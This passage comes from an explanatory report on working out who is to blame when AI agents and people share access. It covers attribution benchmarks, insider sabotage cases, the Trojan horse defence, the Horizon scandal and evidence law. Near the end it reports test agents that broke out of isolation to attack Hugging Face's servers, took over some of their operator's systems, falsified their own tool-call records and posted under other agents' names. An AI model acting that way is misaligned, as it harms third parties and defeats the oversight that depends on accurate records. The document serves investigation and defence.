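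Newer tests allow more complicated answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark for failures that experts can reasonably attribute in more than one way. The benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) inserts faults into teams of agents for medical rehabilitation and financial trading, and accepts an answer only if it identifies exactly the right set of faults.

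*AUDITA* (2026) grades responsibility instead of choosing one culprit. Its formula is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|}$$

where $X^*$ is a smallest set of actions that together caused the outcome, and $W^*$ is the set of other events the analysis must control to show this. Suppose two agents send deletion commands at the same moment, and either would have been enough. Without the first command, the second would still have deleted the volume, and vice versa, so a simple "but for" test clears both agents. The formula gives each a grade of one half.

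*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, warns that an agent could exploit the simple test by spreading an action across several agents so that none seems essential. It calls this "attribution laundering".

### Judging a record that may be false

Nearly all these tests give the judge an accurate record. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) observes that earlier research mainly starts from a given transcript and infers who was responsible. AUDITA's software enforces rules meant to make its record correct by construction. The mistakes inserted into Who&When Pro's runs actually happened in those runs, so a log that includes them is accurate. The candidates for blame in Who&When and TraceElephant are agents or parts of agents, so neither benchmark tests whether a judge can tell an agent's command from an engineer's.

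A judge can reason well from a false entry and still blame the wrong party. BLADE first chooses the decisive step, then names whichever agent the record lists for it. If the second administrator had changed the agent's name in the record, BLADE could find the right step and blame an innocent agent.

The benchmarks leave out some evidence that an investigator of a real incident would want, such as mismatches between records. Magentic-One keeps a separate ledger of the instructions its lead agent gives. In 636 of the 811 runs with inserted mistakes, the inserted event was the only one that differed from its ledger entry. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger when preparing the data so that judges couldn't use it as a shortcut, which was sensible for a test of reasoning.

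Dai and colleagues included falsified records in their tests but measured whether readers noticed the tampering, not whom the readers blamed. A direct test of framing would involve altering a transcript to implicate an innocent person or agent and counting how often the judge accused that party.

HANSARD's threat model includes an agent that expects an investigation and writes excuses into the record as it works. Such an agent could easily mislead a judge that treats an agent's stated reasons as evidence of its motives.

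A judge should also be able to decline to answer. Who&When requires the judge to name one agent and one step for every failure. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) allows the same inserted fault to be found "supported", "ruled out" or "unknown", depending on what the records show.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) analyzes a similar case in which agents pass signed messages to one another. If the receiver reports an invalid signature, an auditor who didn't see the exchange can't tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying. The paper proves that at least one of them is malicious, assuming the message arrived unaltered, and assigns the blame to the pair. Over many exchanges, the malicious agent should appear in more flagged pairs than honest agents do. An investigator looking at a single outage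 has no such history and would have to suspect both.

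## Insiders who shifted blame or destroyed logs

Court files show how insiders have falsified records, because some defendants have admitted doing it. Insiders are current or former employees or contractors who misuse access or knowledge they gained at work.

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli et al., 2005) examined 49 acts of sabotage by insiders at US organisations between 1996 and 2002, mostly in telecommunications and IT but also in government, banking and other critical sectors. The US Secret Service ran the study with CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They used investigators' reports, court records and interviews, and excluded insiders whose main aim was money. Of the saboteurs, 86% had technical jobs, and 59% had already left the organisation they attacked. With so few cases, each insider accounts for about two percentage points.

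### Acting under another name

Only 30% of the insiders used their own usernames. A third used someone else's username and password, and 20% used an account they had created without permission. Others used shared accounts. One man set up remote-access accounts for his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president without telling them. After the company dismissed him, he logged in through these accounts for two weeks before attacking, and nobody noticed. Anyone who relied on the account names would have suspected those three people instead of him.

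Maxwell Schultz, a contractor in a company's IT department, used another person's credentials after the company dismissed him on 14 May 2021. The Justice Department's *Former contractor admits to hacking employer in retaliation for termination* (2025) says he got them by impersonating another contractor. He then ran a script that reset about 2,500 passwords and locked thousands of people out of their computers. He also cleared several system logs. The attack cost the company more than $862,000.

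Investigators first looked into the account Schultz had used, according to the Justice Department's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer’s network* (2026). That was reasonable, but it put an innocent colleague's account under investigation. Clearing logs can make this worse for the account's owner, because the missing entries might have shown that the session came from elsewhere. Neither announcement explains what led investigators from the account to Schultz. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, and in 2026 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He must also repay $862,516.74.

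### Culprits on the repair team

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer who administered his employer's AWS account. Prosecutors call the employer "Company-1", but The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* identifies it as Ubiquiti. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, Sharp downloaded gigabytes of confidential data. According to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he changed how long the company kept its logs. He also renamed session files to make coworkers seem responsible.

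Shortening a log's retention period can be harder to recognise as tampering than deleting a file, because the system may then discard the entries on schedule. An investigator who finds a log shorter than expected should check when the retention setting last changed and which account changed it. Forward integrity would have protected little against Sharp, since he had administrator access before the theft began.

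In January 2021, while working on the team repairing the damage, Sharp sent Ubiquiti a ransom note, posing as an outside attacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed weakness in the company's systems. When Ubiquiti refused, he published some of the files.

After the FBI searched his home that March, Sharp posed as an anonymous whistleblower and told the press that an unidentified hacker had gained full control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The company's share price fell by about 20% in two days. By then Sharp had blamed both his coworkers and an outsider, and either story could divert suspicion from him even if it didn't hold up for long.

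One insider in Keeney and colleagues' study also helped with a repair and used it to frame his supervisor. While responding to a network failure, which he fixed fairly quickly, he downloaded a logic bomb (destructive code set to run later) and added a false log entry showing that his supervisor had downloaded it. The code never ran, but he presented it and the log entry as evidence that the supervisor had caused the failure. Anyone who checked for the file would have found it, which would have seemed to confirm the false entry.

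Both men had a legitimate reason to work on the affected systems. A company may be unable to keep every suspect off the repair team, because the administrator who knows the system best is often the one who can fix it. But the company can first copy the logs to storage outside the team's control.

### The records that exposed Sharp

Sharp had hidden his home network address with Surfshark, a virtual private network that passes a user's traffic through its own servers so that the target sees the network's address instead of the user's. During the theft, Sharp's home internet connection failed briefly. The Record reports that when it came back, a log captured his home address as he ran commands to copy code from GitHub. An FBI official called this "a simple technical glitch" in the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*.

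GitHub receives such commands on its own machines, so Sharp presumably could not alter the original log entry, though he could alter the AWS logs he administered. However, a home IP address identifies only an internet connection, which anyone in the house could have been using.

A purchase record linked Sharp more directly to the VPN. The Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* says he told FBI agents that he hadn't used Surfshark before Ubiquiti discovered the breach. When the agents showed him records of a purchase in July 2020, months before the theft, Sharp replied that someone else must have used his PayPal account.

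His answer resembles the engineer's defence in the 02:14 incident, but anyone else using Sharp's PayPal account would also have needed to use his home connection at the right moment. The FBI had also seized a laptop that Sharp had used to steal the data. No single piece of this evidence was conclusive, but together it made another culprit unlikely. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023. Three months later a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

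### A question to an AI tool

On 18 February 2025 Opexus, a software contractor to more than 45 US federal agencies, dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting. The company had just discovered that Sohaib had a criminal record. It cut off his access promptly but left Muneeb's connection open. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives these approximate times for what followed:

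| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 pm | Opexus disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 pm | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb tells him that he is still connected |
| 4:56 pm | Muneeb deletes the first database |
| 4:58 pm | Muneeb deletes a production database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 pm | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
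| 5:14 pm | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
| 5:44 pm | Muneeb asks the tool a second question about clearing logs |
| 5:52 pm | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |

By these times, Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average, although according to a later announcement the deletions took several hours. A quick series of deletions is therefore not a sign that an agent was responsible. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost several days of public-records requests.

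A server log can show that an account deleted a database, but not whether the user meant to. The question at 4:59 is useful evidence because whoever asked how to clear the logs a minute after the deletion evidently knew about it and wanted to hide it. The question doesn't prove who typed it, and prosecutors don't say in the indictment where they found it. If the tool ran on its provider's servers, the provider may have had a copy that wiping a laptop could not remove.

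A recording helped connect the commands to people. In Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026), a reporter recalls wondering how the government had obtained a verbatim transcript of the brothers' conversation during the deletions. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime* attributes it to their failure to stop recording the meeting in which they lost their jobs. Three days later, according to the indictment, an accomplice wiped both men's work laptops by reinstalling the operating systems, but the recording evidently survived.

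Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. He faces up to 21 years in prison, and the court originally scheduled his sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but not which brother it is for.

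The indictment attributes all the deletions to Muneeb, since Sohaib's attempt to connect had failed. The jury still convicted Sohaib for his part in the conspiracy. Even a perfect record of who issued each command would not have identified everyone held responsible for the deletions.

### How investigators identified the 49 insiders

Keeney and colleagues found that 76% of insiders tried to conceal something: 31% their identity, 12% their actions and 33% both. Investigators used several kinds of evidence to identify them, often in combination:

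| Evidence | Share of insiders it helped identify |
|---|---|
| System logs | 70% |
| The insider's own network address | 33% |
| Phone records | 28% |
| Username | 24% |
| Auditing procedures | 13% |

If the figures for concealment and system logs cover the same cases, then in at least 46% of those cases the insider tried to hide and logs still helped identify them. Records of remote connections contributed to 73% of the cases that logs helped to solve, more than any other kind of log. Keeney and colleagues don't report how many of these logs were beyond the insider's control, so we can't tell from the 70% figure how much independent records help.

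Usernames were much less useful, probably because so few insiders used their own. Keeney and colleagues caution that even when a username pointed to the right person, investigators needed corroboration because an intruder might be trying to frame someone.

In one case, an organisation's server logs led investigators to a series of remote connections, which an internet provider's records linked to a former consultant's home computer. Phone records probably mattered more in the study than they would now, because many people connected by dial-up at the time. The purchase record in Sharp's case shows that other companies can still hold evidence a suspect has overlooked.

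### Concealment that worked

All these figures describe insiders who were identified. Keeney and colleagues found their cases in news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations, and prosecutors had charged 90% of the insiders. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that unreported cases may differ. Organisations sometimes don't report incidents because the damage is small, the evidence is weak or they fear bad publicity.

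Suppose investigators catch every insider who doesn't try to hide, but only half of those who do. Of every 100 insiders caught, 76 had tried to hide, so another 76 would have escaped. The true share who tried to hide would then be 152 out of 176, or about 86%. Nobody knows the real escape rate, so the study can't show how often concealment works.

Successful framing is even harder to count. If investigators had believed the false entry about the supervisor, the case might have been filed as sabotage by the supervisor. Companies may also be unable to tell whether an insider or an outsider was behind an electronic crime or intrusion. Keeney and colleagues cite a 2004 survey of 500 security and law-enforcement executives in which only 70% could do so.

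One of the 49 insiders, a software developer who had lost his job just before Christmas, used a former coworker's account to deface his old employer's website and email customers their own passwords. The company investigated but failed to identify him. Six weeks later he attacked again, resetting all the network's passwords and changing 4,000 prices. This time investigators identified him, and he went to prison for five months. He might not have appeared in the study if he had stopped after the first attack.

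### Blaming an AI agent

None of these insiders blamed an AI agent for their own deliberate act. This is weak evidence of what people would do now, because Sharp and Schultz committed their crimes in 2020 and 2021, before companies commonly let agents run commands on their servers. The Akhters used an AI tool for advice but, in the prosecutors' account, did not blame it. The evidence that someone could frame an agent is much stronger than the evidence that anyone has. Li and colleagues showed that three coding agents would accept a forged session record, but their study tested software, not human behavior.

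The closest precedent in Keeney and colleagues' study is a respected employee who sabotaged his company's test servers to hide that he was missing deadlines. He stopped programs, reformatted disks and cut cables to make the servers fail. His excuse depended on people believing that equipment breaks. Today an employee could blame an AI agent in a similar way, much as some defendants have blamed malware.

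Several of the insiders' methods would also work for shifting blame onto an agent. A person could use the agent's credential, as Schultz used a colleague's, or relabel a session, as Sharp did. Reducing how long a harness keeps transcripts could remove the record that would clear the agent. The engineer who ran the agent would also be an obvious choice for the repair team, and might be the person investigators ask for the transcript.

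An agent may be easier to frame than a colleague. The owner of the account that Schultz used might have been able to show that they were elsewhere, or at least have denied doing it. An agent's denial is only new text based on a transcript that the suspect may have edited. A person might also feel less guilty about framing an agent, because it wouldn't suffer from the blame. At least 84% of the insiders in the study were motivated partly by revenge, but someone who blames an agent may only want to avoid punishment for a mistake.

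Some of the evidence that exposed these insiders would be less useful in a dispute over an agent. Sharp's home IP address mattered because it distinguished him from an outsider, but the engineer and the agent in the 02:14 incident share a network address. The model vendor's log would be more useful. If the engineer asked the same vendor's model how to hide evidence, the log could contain that question.

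## Court disputes over whether a person or a machine did it

Courts heard disputes over whether a person or a machine was responsible long before companies ran AI agents. In 2003, a jury acquitted a British teenager who blamed malware for an attack that came from his computer. Around the same time, the British Post Office was blaming branch managers for losses that existed only in its faulty software, and courts convicted hundreds of the managers.

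### Aaron Caffrey and the Port of Houston

On 20 September 2001 an attack slowed the web servers of the Port of Houston in Texas and cut shipping and mooring companies off from the port's information. The prosecution and defence later agreed that the attack came from Aaron Caffrey's home PC in Dorset (The Register, 2003). Prosecutors said Caffrey had been aiming at another chat-room user and hit Houston by mistake. The alleged motive was revenge on a woman who had been rude about his American girlfriend (Arthur, 2003, *Teenage hacker cleared of crashing Houston's computer system*).

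Forensic examiners found attack tools on Caffrey's PC, including a script labelled "coded by Aaron". They found no trace of a Trojan horse, a program that looks harmless but hides a malicious function. Caffrey told the jury that attackers had used a Trojan to take over his PC, launch the attack and plant the evidence, and that the Trojan had then deleted itself. The prosecution replied that no such technology existed, according to *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), a note from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

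According to a report of the judge's summing-up carried by Packet Storm, the jury had to decide whether Caffrey or unidentified remote attackers had started the attack, and who had written the script. The jurors acquitted Caffrey after three hours.

English juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure why the defence worked. But the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Caffrey himself launched the attack, and its best evidence identified only his computer. His story also fitted almost anything an examiner might find on the disk, since he could say that attackers had planted the tools and that the missing Trojan had erased itself. The prosecution's answer was weak because malware that left no copy of itself on disk already existed. Two months before the Houston attack, the Code Red worm had spread between web servers while running only in memory.

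The acquittal did not establish that there had been a Trojan. It meant only that the jury wasn't sure of Caffrey's guilt.

### Testing a claim that malware did it

Lawyers call this argument the Trojan horse defence, and other defendants used it at about the same time. In two British cases over illegal images, examiners did find Trojans on the defendants' computers, which was much stronger evidence than Caffrey had. Brenner and Carrier (2004) mention an American accountant who was acquitted of tax evasion after blaming a virus for errors in his own documents, although the virus had apparently not affected his clients' documents.

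Some experts feared that the defence would become routine. In a report on the Caffrey verdict circulated by Information Security News, the security expert Richard Starnes warned that future defendants might infect their own machines to have something to blame. Brenner, Carrier and Henninger (2004), in *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, thought the defence's success might be temporary and partly due to the public's unfamiliarity with computers. They seem to have been right about criminal trials. In the following decade, no published American criminal case ended in an acquittal with malware as the main defence, although some defendants used the defence as leverage in plea negotiations.

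Examiners also learned to test the claim instead of just looking for a Trojan. Brenner and Carrier call for routine malware scans, reverse engineering of whatever turns up, and a reconstruction of events on the machine. An examiner can then work through several questions:

1. Is there malware on the computer, or any sign that there used to be?
2. Could that malware have carried out the act, or does it only display advertisements, for example?
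3. Was it installed and running at the time? Malware that arrived after the attack can't have caused it, and may be the kind of planted excuse that Starnes described.
4. What was the user doing just before and after? A private email sent from the same keyboard a minute earlier would suggest that the owner was there.

*Trojan defense revisited* (2020) argues that, because of sophisticated malware, traditional examination of storage is no longer enough to refute the Trojan defence. Examiners therefore also want the contents of the computer's memory and network records. After Caffrey's acquittal, *The giant wooden horse did* (Rasch, 2004), by a former head of the US Justice Department's computer-crime unit, recommended audit logs and strong authentication.

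An engineer who blames an agent for the 02:14 deletion starts in a stronger position than Caffrey did, because nobody doubts that the agent was running, that it could delete a volume, or that it had the engineer's token. But the claim is easier to check, because an agent normally leaves a transcript on the workstation and a second record with the model's vendor, whereas a Trojan's author tries to leave no trace.

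How much doubt the engineer needs to raise depends on who is deciding. A criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. An English civil court only asks which account is more likely, and an employer may dismiss someone on less evidence than a criminal conviction requires.

### How Horizon made errors look like theft

Subpostmasters run most British post offices as independent businesses. From 1999 the Post Office had them use Horizon, an accounting system supplied and operated by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and cash delivery, and calculated how much money the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the subpostmaster.

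A fault discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how Horizon could report a loss when no money was missing. A subpostmaster recorded an £8,000 delivery of cash. The screen failed to clear, and pressing the key again recorded the delivery three more times. Horizon counted £32,000 in deliveries when only £8,000 had arrived, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

A theft of £24,000 would have produced the same shortfall in the accounts. Some subpostmasters paid such sums out of their savings. Others signed accounts stating that they held cash they didn't have, because they had to balance the books before they could carry on trading. This exposed them to a charge of false accounting, even if a software fault had caused the shortfall.

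The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites a reported total of more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 in the previous 11 years, most of them after the Post Office began using an early version of Horizon in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise alone didn't prove that Horizon was faulty, since better accounting might have caught more thieves, but it was a good reason to test the system before prosecuting more people.

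### Remote access and the audit records

For years the Post Office denied that anyone outside a branch could change that branch's accounts. This mattered because a subpostmaster who hadn't taken any money needed some other explanation for a shortfall. After 555 subpostmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

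In the first version of Horizon, support staff could insert a transaction through the branch's own counter terminal, so that it appeared to come from the branch. The 02:14 incident involved the same shared-credential problem, but in Horizon's case the other party was a supplier the subpostmaster might never have heard of. Support staff used this access to repair faulty data, so they needn't have meant any harm.

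Logs of the support staff's work could have resolved some of the uncertainty, although from 2009 to July 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most privileged users recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between.

Fujitsu also kept a detailed audit record of branch transactions. The Post Office could request extracts through an Audit Record Query, as Patterson (2023) calls it in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*. Subpostmasters could not request them and could see only the more limited reports available in the branch, which often weren't enough to work out what had caused a shortfall. The Post Office often relied on simpler management reports instead of asking for the full record.

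A dispute at Lepton in West Yorkshire shows that blame could depend on which records were checked. In October 2012, a customer's £76.09 phone-bill payment was recorded as cancelled under a branch clerk's username, and the Post Office billed the branch for the money. The subpostmaster denied cancelling anything. Fuller data from Fujitsu showed that Horizon had cancelled the payment automatically after a lost connection. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, warned in an internal report that neither the management reports nor the usual audit extracts made such automatic corrections clear.

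Fujitsu's audit record was also not independent in the sense used here, because Fujitsu kept the record while it ran Horizon and could alter branch accounts.

### What the High Court decided

Fraser ruled in the subpostmasters' favour. He found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and called the original version "not remotely robust". The 2010 replacement was somewhat better but still had many faults. He considered only the version in use at the time of the trial to be relatively robust.

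The judge did not decide what had caused each claimant's loss. In the copy of the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), he explains that he made only the findings needed to answer the questions about Horizon and left everything else to later judgments. He found that software or a Fujitsu employee could have produced a shortfall. That is enough to make many convictions unsafe, but it doesn't show who or what produced any particular shortfall.

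Re-examining every case would have taken years, and many of the records were gone. Parliament instead quashed the convictions as a group through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear a few people who had stolen money. Scotland passed its own Act soon afterwards.

By June 2025 the government's compensation schemes had paid about £1 billion to more than 7,300 people, and payments have continued since. Many recipients had never been prosecuted but had covered false shortfalls with their own money. Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks, also led to convictions, and the first appeal has reached the Court of Appeal. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that the Post Office is opposing the appeal, despite an influential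 group's advice that there is a clear case that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

### The presumption that a computer was working

English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Courts there presume that a computer was "operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant can rebut this presumption by producing evidence of a fault.

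*Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement, and Parliament repealed it in 1999. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

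The presumption can leave a defendant needing evidence they can't get. A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault reports and audit data, and a court was unlikely to order them to search for more unless the subpostmaster could already point to a problem. The Ministry of Justice rightly blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, but the presumption made those failures more damaging because prosecutors could win without showing that Horizon worked.

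For the 02:14 incident, the presumption would let a court accept that the storage service correctly logged a request with the engineer's token, but it would not support the inference that the engineer typed the command.

The government asked for views on reform in January 2025. According to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* (2025), the proposed scope covered software-generated evidence, including evidence from AI, but excluded evidence that a device merely captures or records. Horizon's shortfall figures would presumably count as generated, because the software calculated them. An ordinary server log might count as recorded and fall outside the reform, although the Lepton dispute shows that a record of who did what can also mislead. Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, instead suggested three levels of scrutiny, one of them for complex AI systems.

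In early 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed amendments to the Victims and Courts Bill. The first would have brought back section 69. A second would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records the debate on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, said that the minister wanted to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He noted that France, Germany and India were all stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. The amendment's sponsor then withdrew it.

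According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the potentially severe consequences of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. It approved a narrower set of amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers. These would encourage lawyers to follow conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One is that if a machine's statement depends on information a person supplied, somebody must prove that the information was accurate. Enforcing this condition is worthwhile, but it wouldn't have exposed a bug that multiplied a correct entry by four.

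The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left out even these amendments. Most of the rules came into force on 5 October, and the presumption remained unchanged.

The objection about cost has some force, since almost every prosecution now involves a phone or a computer. But a court could keep accepting unchallenged records and require proof only when a defendant gives a specific reason for doubt, provided the defendant can get the records needed to find one.

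### Evidence from machines in American courts

The US federal courts are considering a related rule, proposed Rule 707, which was published in draft in 2025. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and a human giving the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. Like expert testimony, the output would have to be based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

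Public comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI in the courtroom*. In May the judges' committee responsible for the draft declined to recommend it for the time being, revised the text and planned further study, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence had already taken effect on 6 March, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

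The federal proposal could matter if a company had an AI model judge a transcript and offered its verdict in court as proof that the agent caused an outage. The verdict might well fail the test, given how often such models choose the wrong step. A CloudTrail entry would probably fall outside the rule because it records a request and contains no opinion. Existing federal rules allow a qualified person to certify records from a system that produces accurate results, or to certify a copy of a file, typically by comparing hashes.

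All these rules, like the English presumption, determine what a court may consider when deciding who acted and how much proof the evidence needs first, but they don't answer the question itself.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires certain records to exist before a dispute arises. Only systems it classes as high-risk are covered, and these must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. By comparison, Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default.

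These logs can help show who acted, but they may not be enough. The Act requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, and those logs must record who checked each match. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't expressly require logs to distinguish an agent's actions from a person's or to be tamper-evident.

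The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

Many infrastructure agents will never be subject to the requirements for high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of electricity and water. An agent that helps one engineer clear disk space probably isn't a safety component, even if it can destroy a production database.

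### California's AB 316

A California law known as AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the law, such defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault. The law doesn't set out how developers, modifiers and users should share liability, so a jury might still put too much of it on the nearest person, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

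If customers sued the company in California over the 02:14 deletion, the company could not escape liability by arguing that its agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that the second administrator, not the agent, sent the command, but it would need the logs to support that claim.

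## An investigation in which agents had altered their own records

In the Horizon cases, the organisations under suspicion kept the best records. The same was true in an inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but there the agents under investigation had also falsified some of the records.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents left one another messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.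 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the attack to 10–13 July. In its longer technical report, OpenAI says the agents used login credentials they found on the public internet, ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How the two companies connected their evidence

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records. It could tell that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

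On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate its agents' activity. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI says Hugging Face's investigators had also found that account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

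This is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and it doesn't depend on any agent's transcript. The agents may have been able to alter some of Hugging Face's records, since they had gained administrator access to parts of its systems. But an agent that wanted to mislead investigators is unlikely to have planted evidence pointing to OpenAI.

It was harder to establish which agent had done what. The message board didn't check who was posting, so agents chose their own names. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but METR counted only 429 signed messages by the end of that day, out of more than 63,000. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. The investigators eventually found that a name usually belonged to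 a single agent, but they needed the transcripts to show this.

### Evidence chosen by the company under investigation

METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the inquiry with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works.

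The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They also had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

OpenAI originally planned a single visit, but invited the researchers back twice:

| Visit | New evidence | Result |
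|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full copy of the message board late on the last day | A draft that drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Answers about how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts | The researchers found that most of the attack was missing from them |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had | The researchers discovered the falsified tool calls |

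OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents in the transcripts, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

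There is no sign that OpenAI chose these transcripts to mislead anyone. But a search for known steps in a break-in can easily miss agents that planned, recruited others or passed on files. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule that an outsider could assess, supplying the ExploitGym transcripts from 7–13 July that mentioned the board's location. If the inquiry had ended after the first visit, investigators would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate in their report, because the first search for deception had missed the falsified calls.

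OpenAI also limited what the inquiry could cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the inquiry's period as 7–13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from 7–13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore couldn't say much about who at OpenAI should answer for the attack. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call had advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

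OpenAI told the researchers that it had erased an older message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, and they saw only one transcript from before then. But OpenAI says in its technical report that it preserved the storage of the system it took offline. If that storage includes the old messages, investigators could still examine them.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering that such a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These are good reasons to read the report critically, although METR did publish the finding that OpenAI's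 first selection had missed most of the activity.

### Tracing messages and reconstructing times

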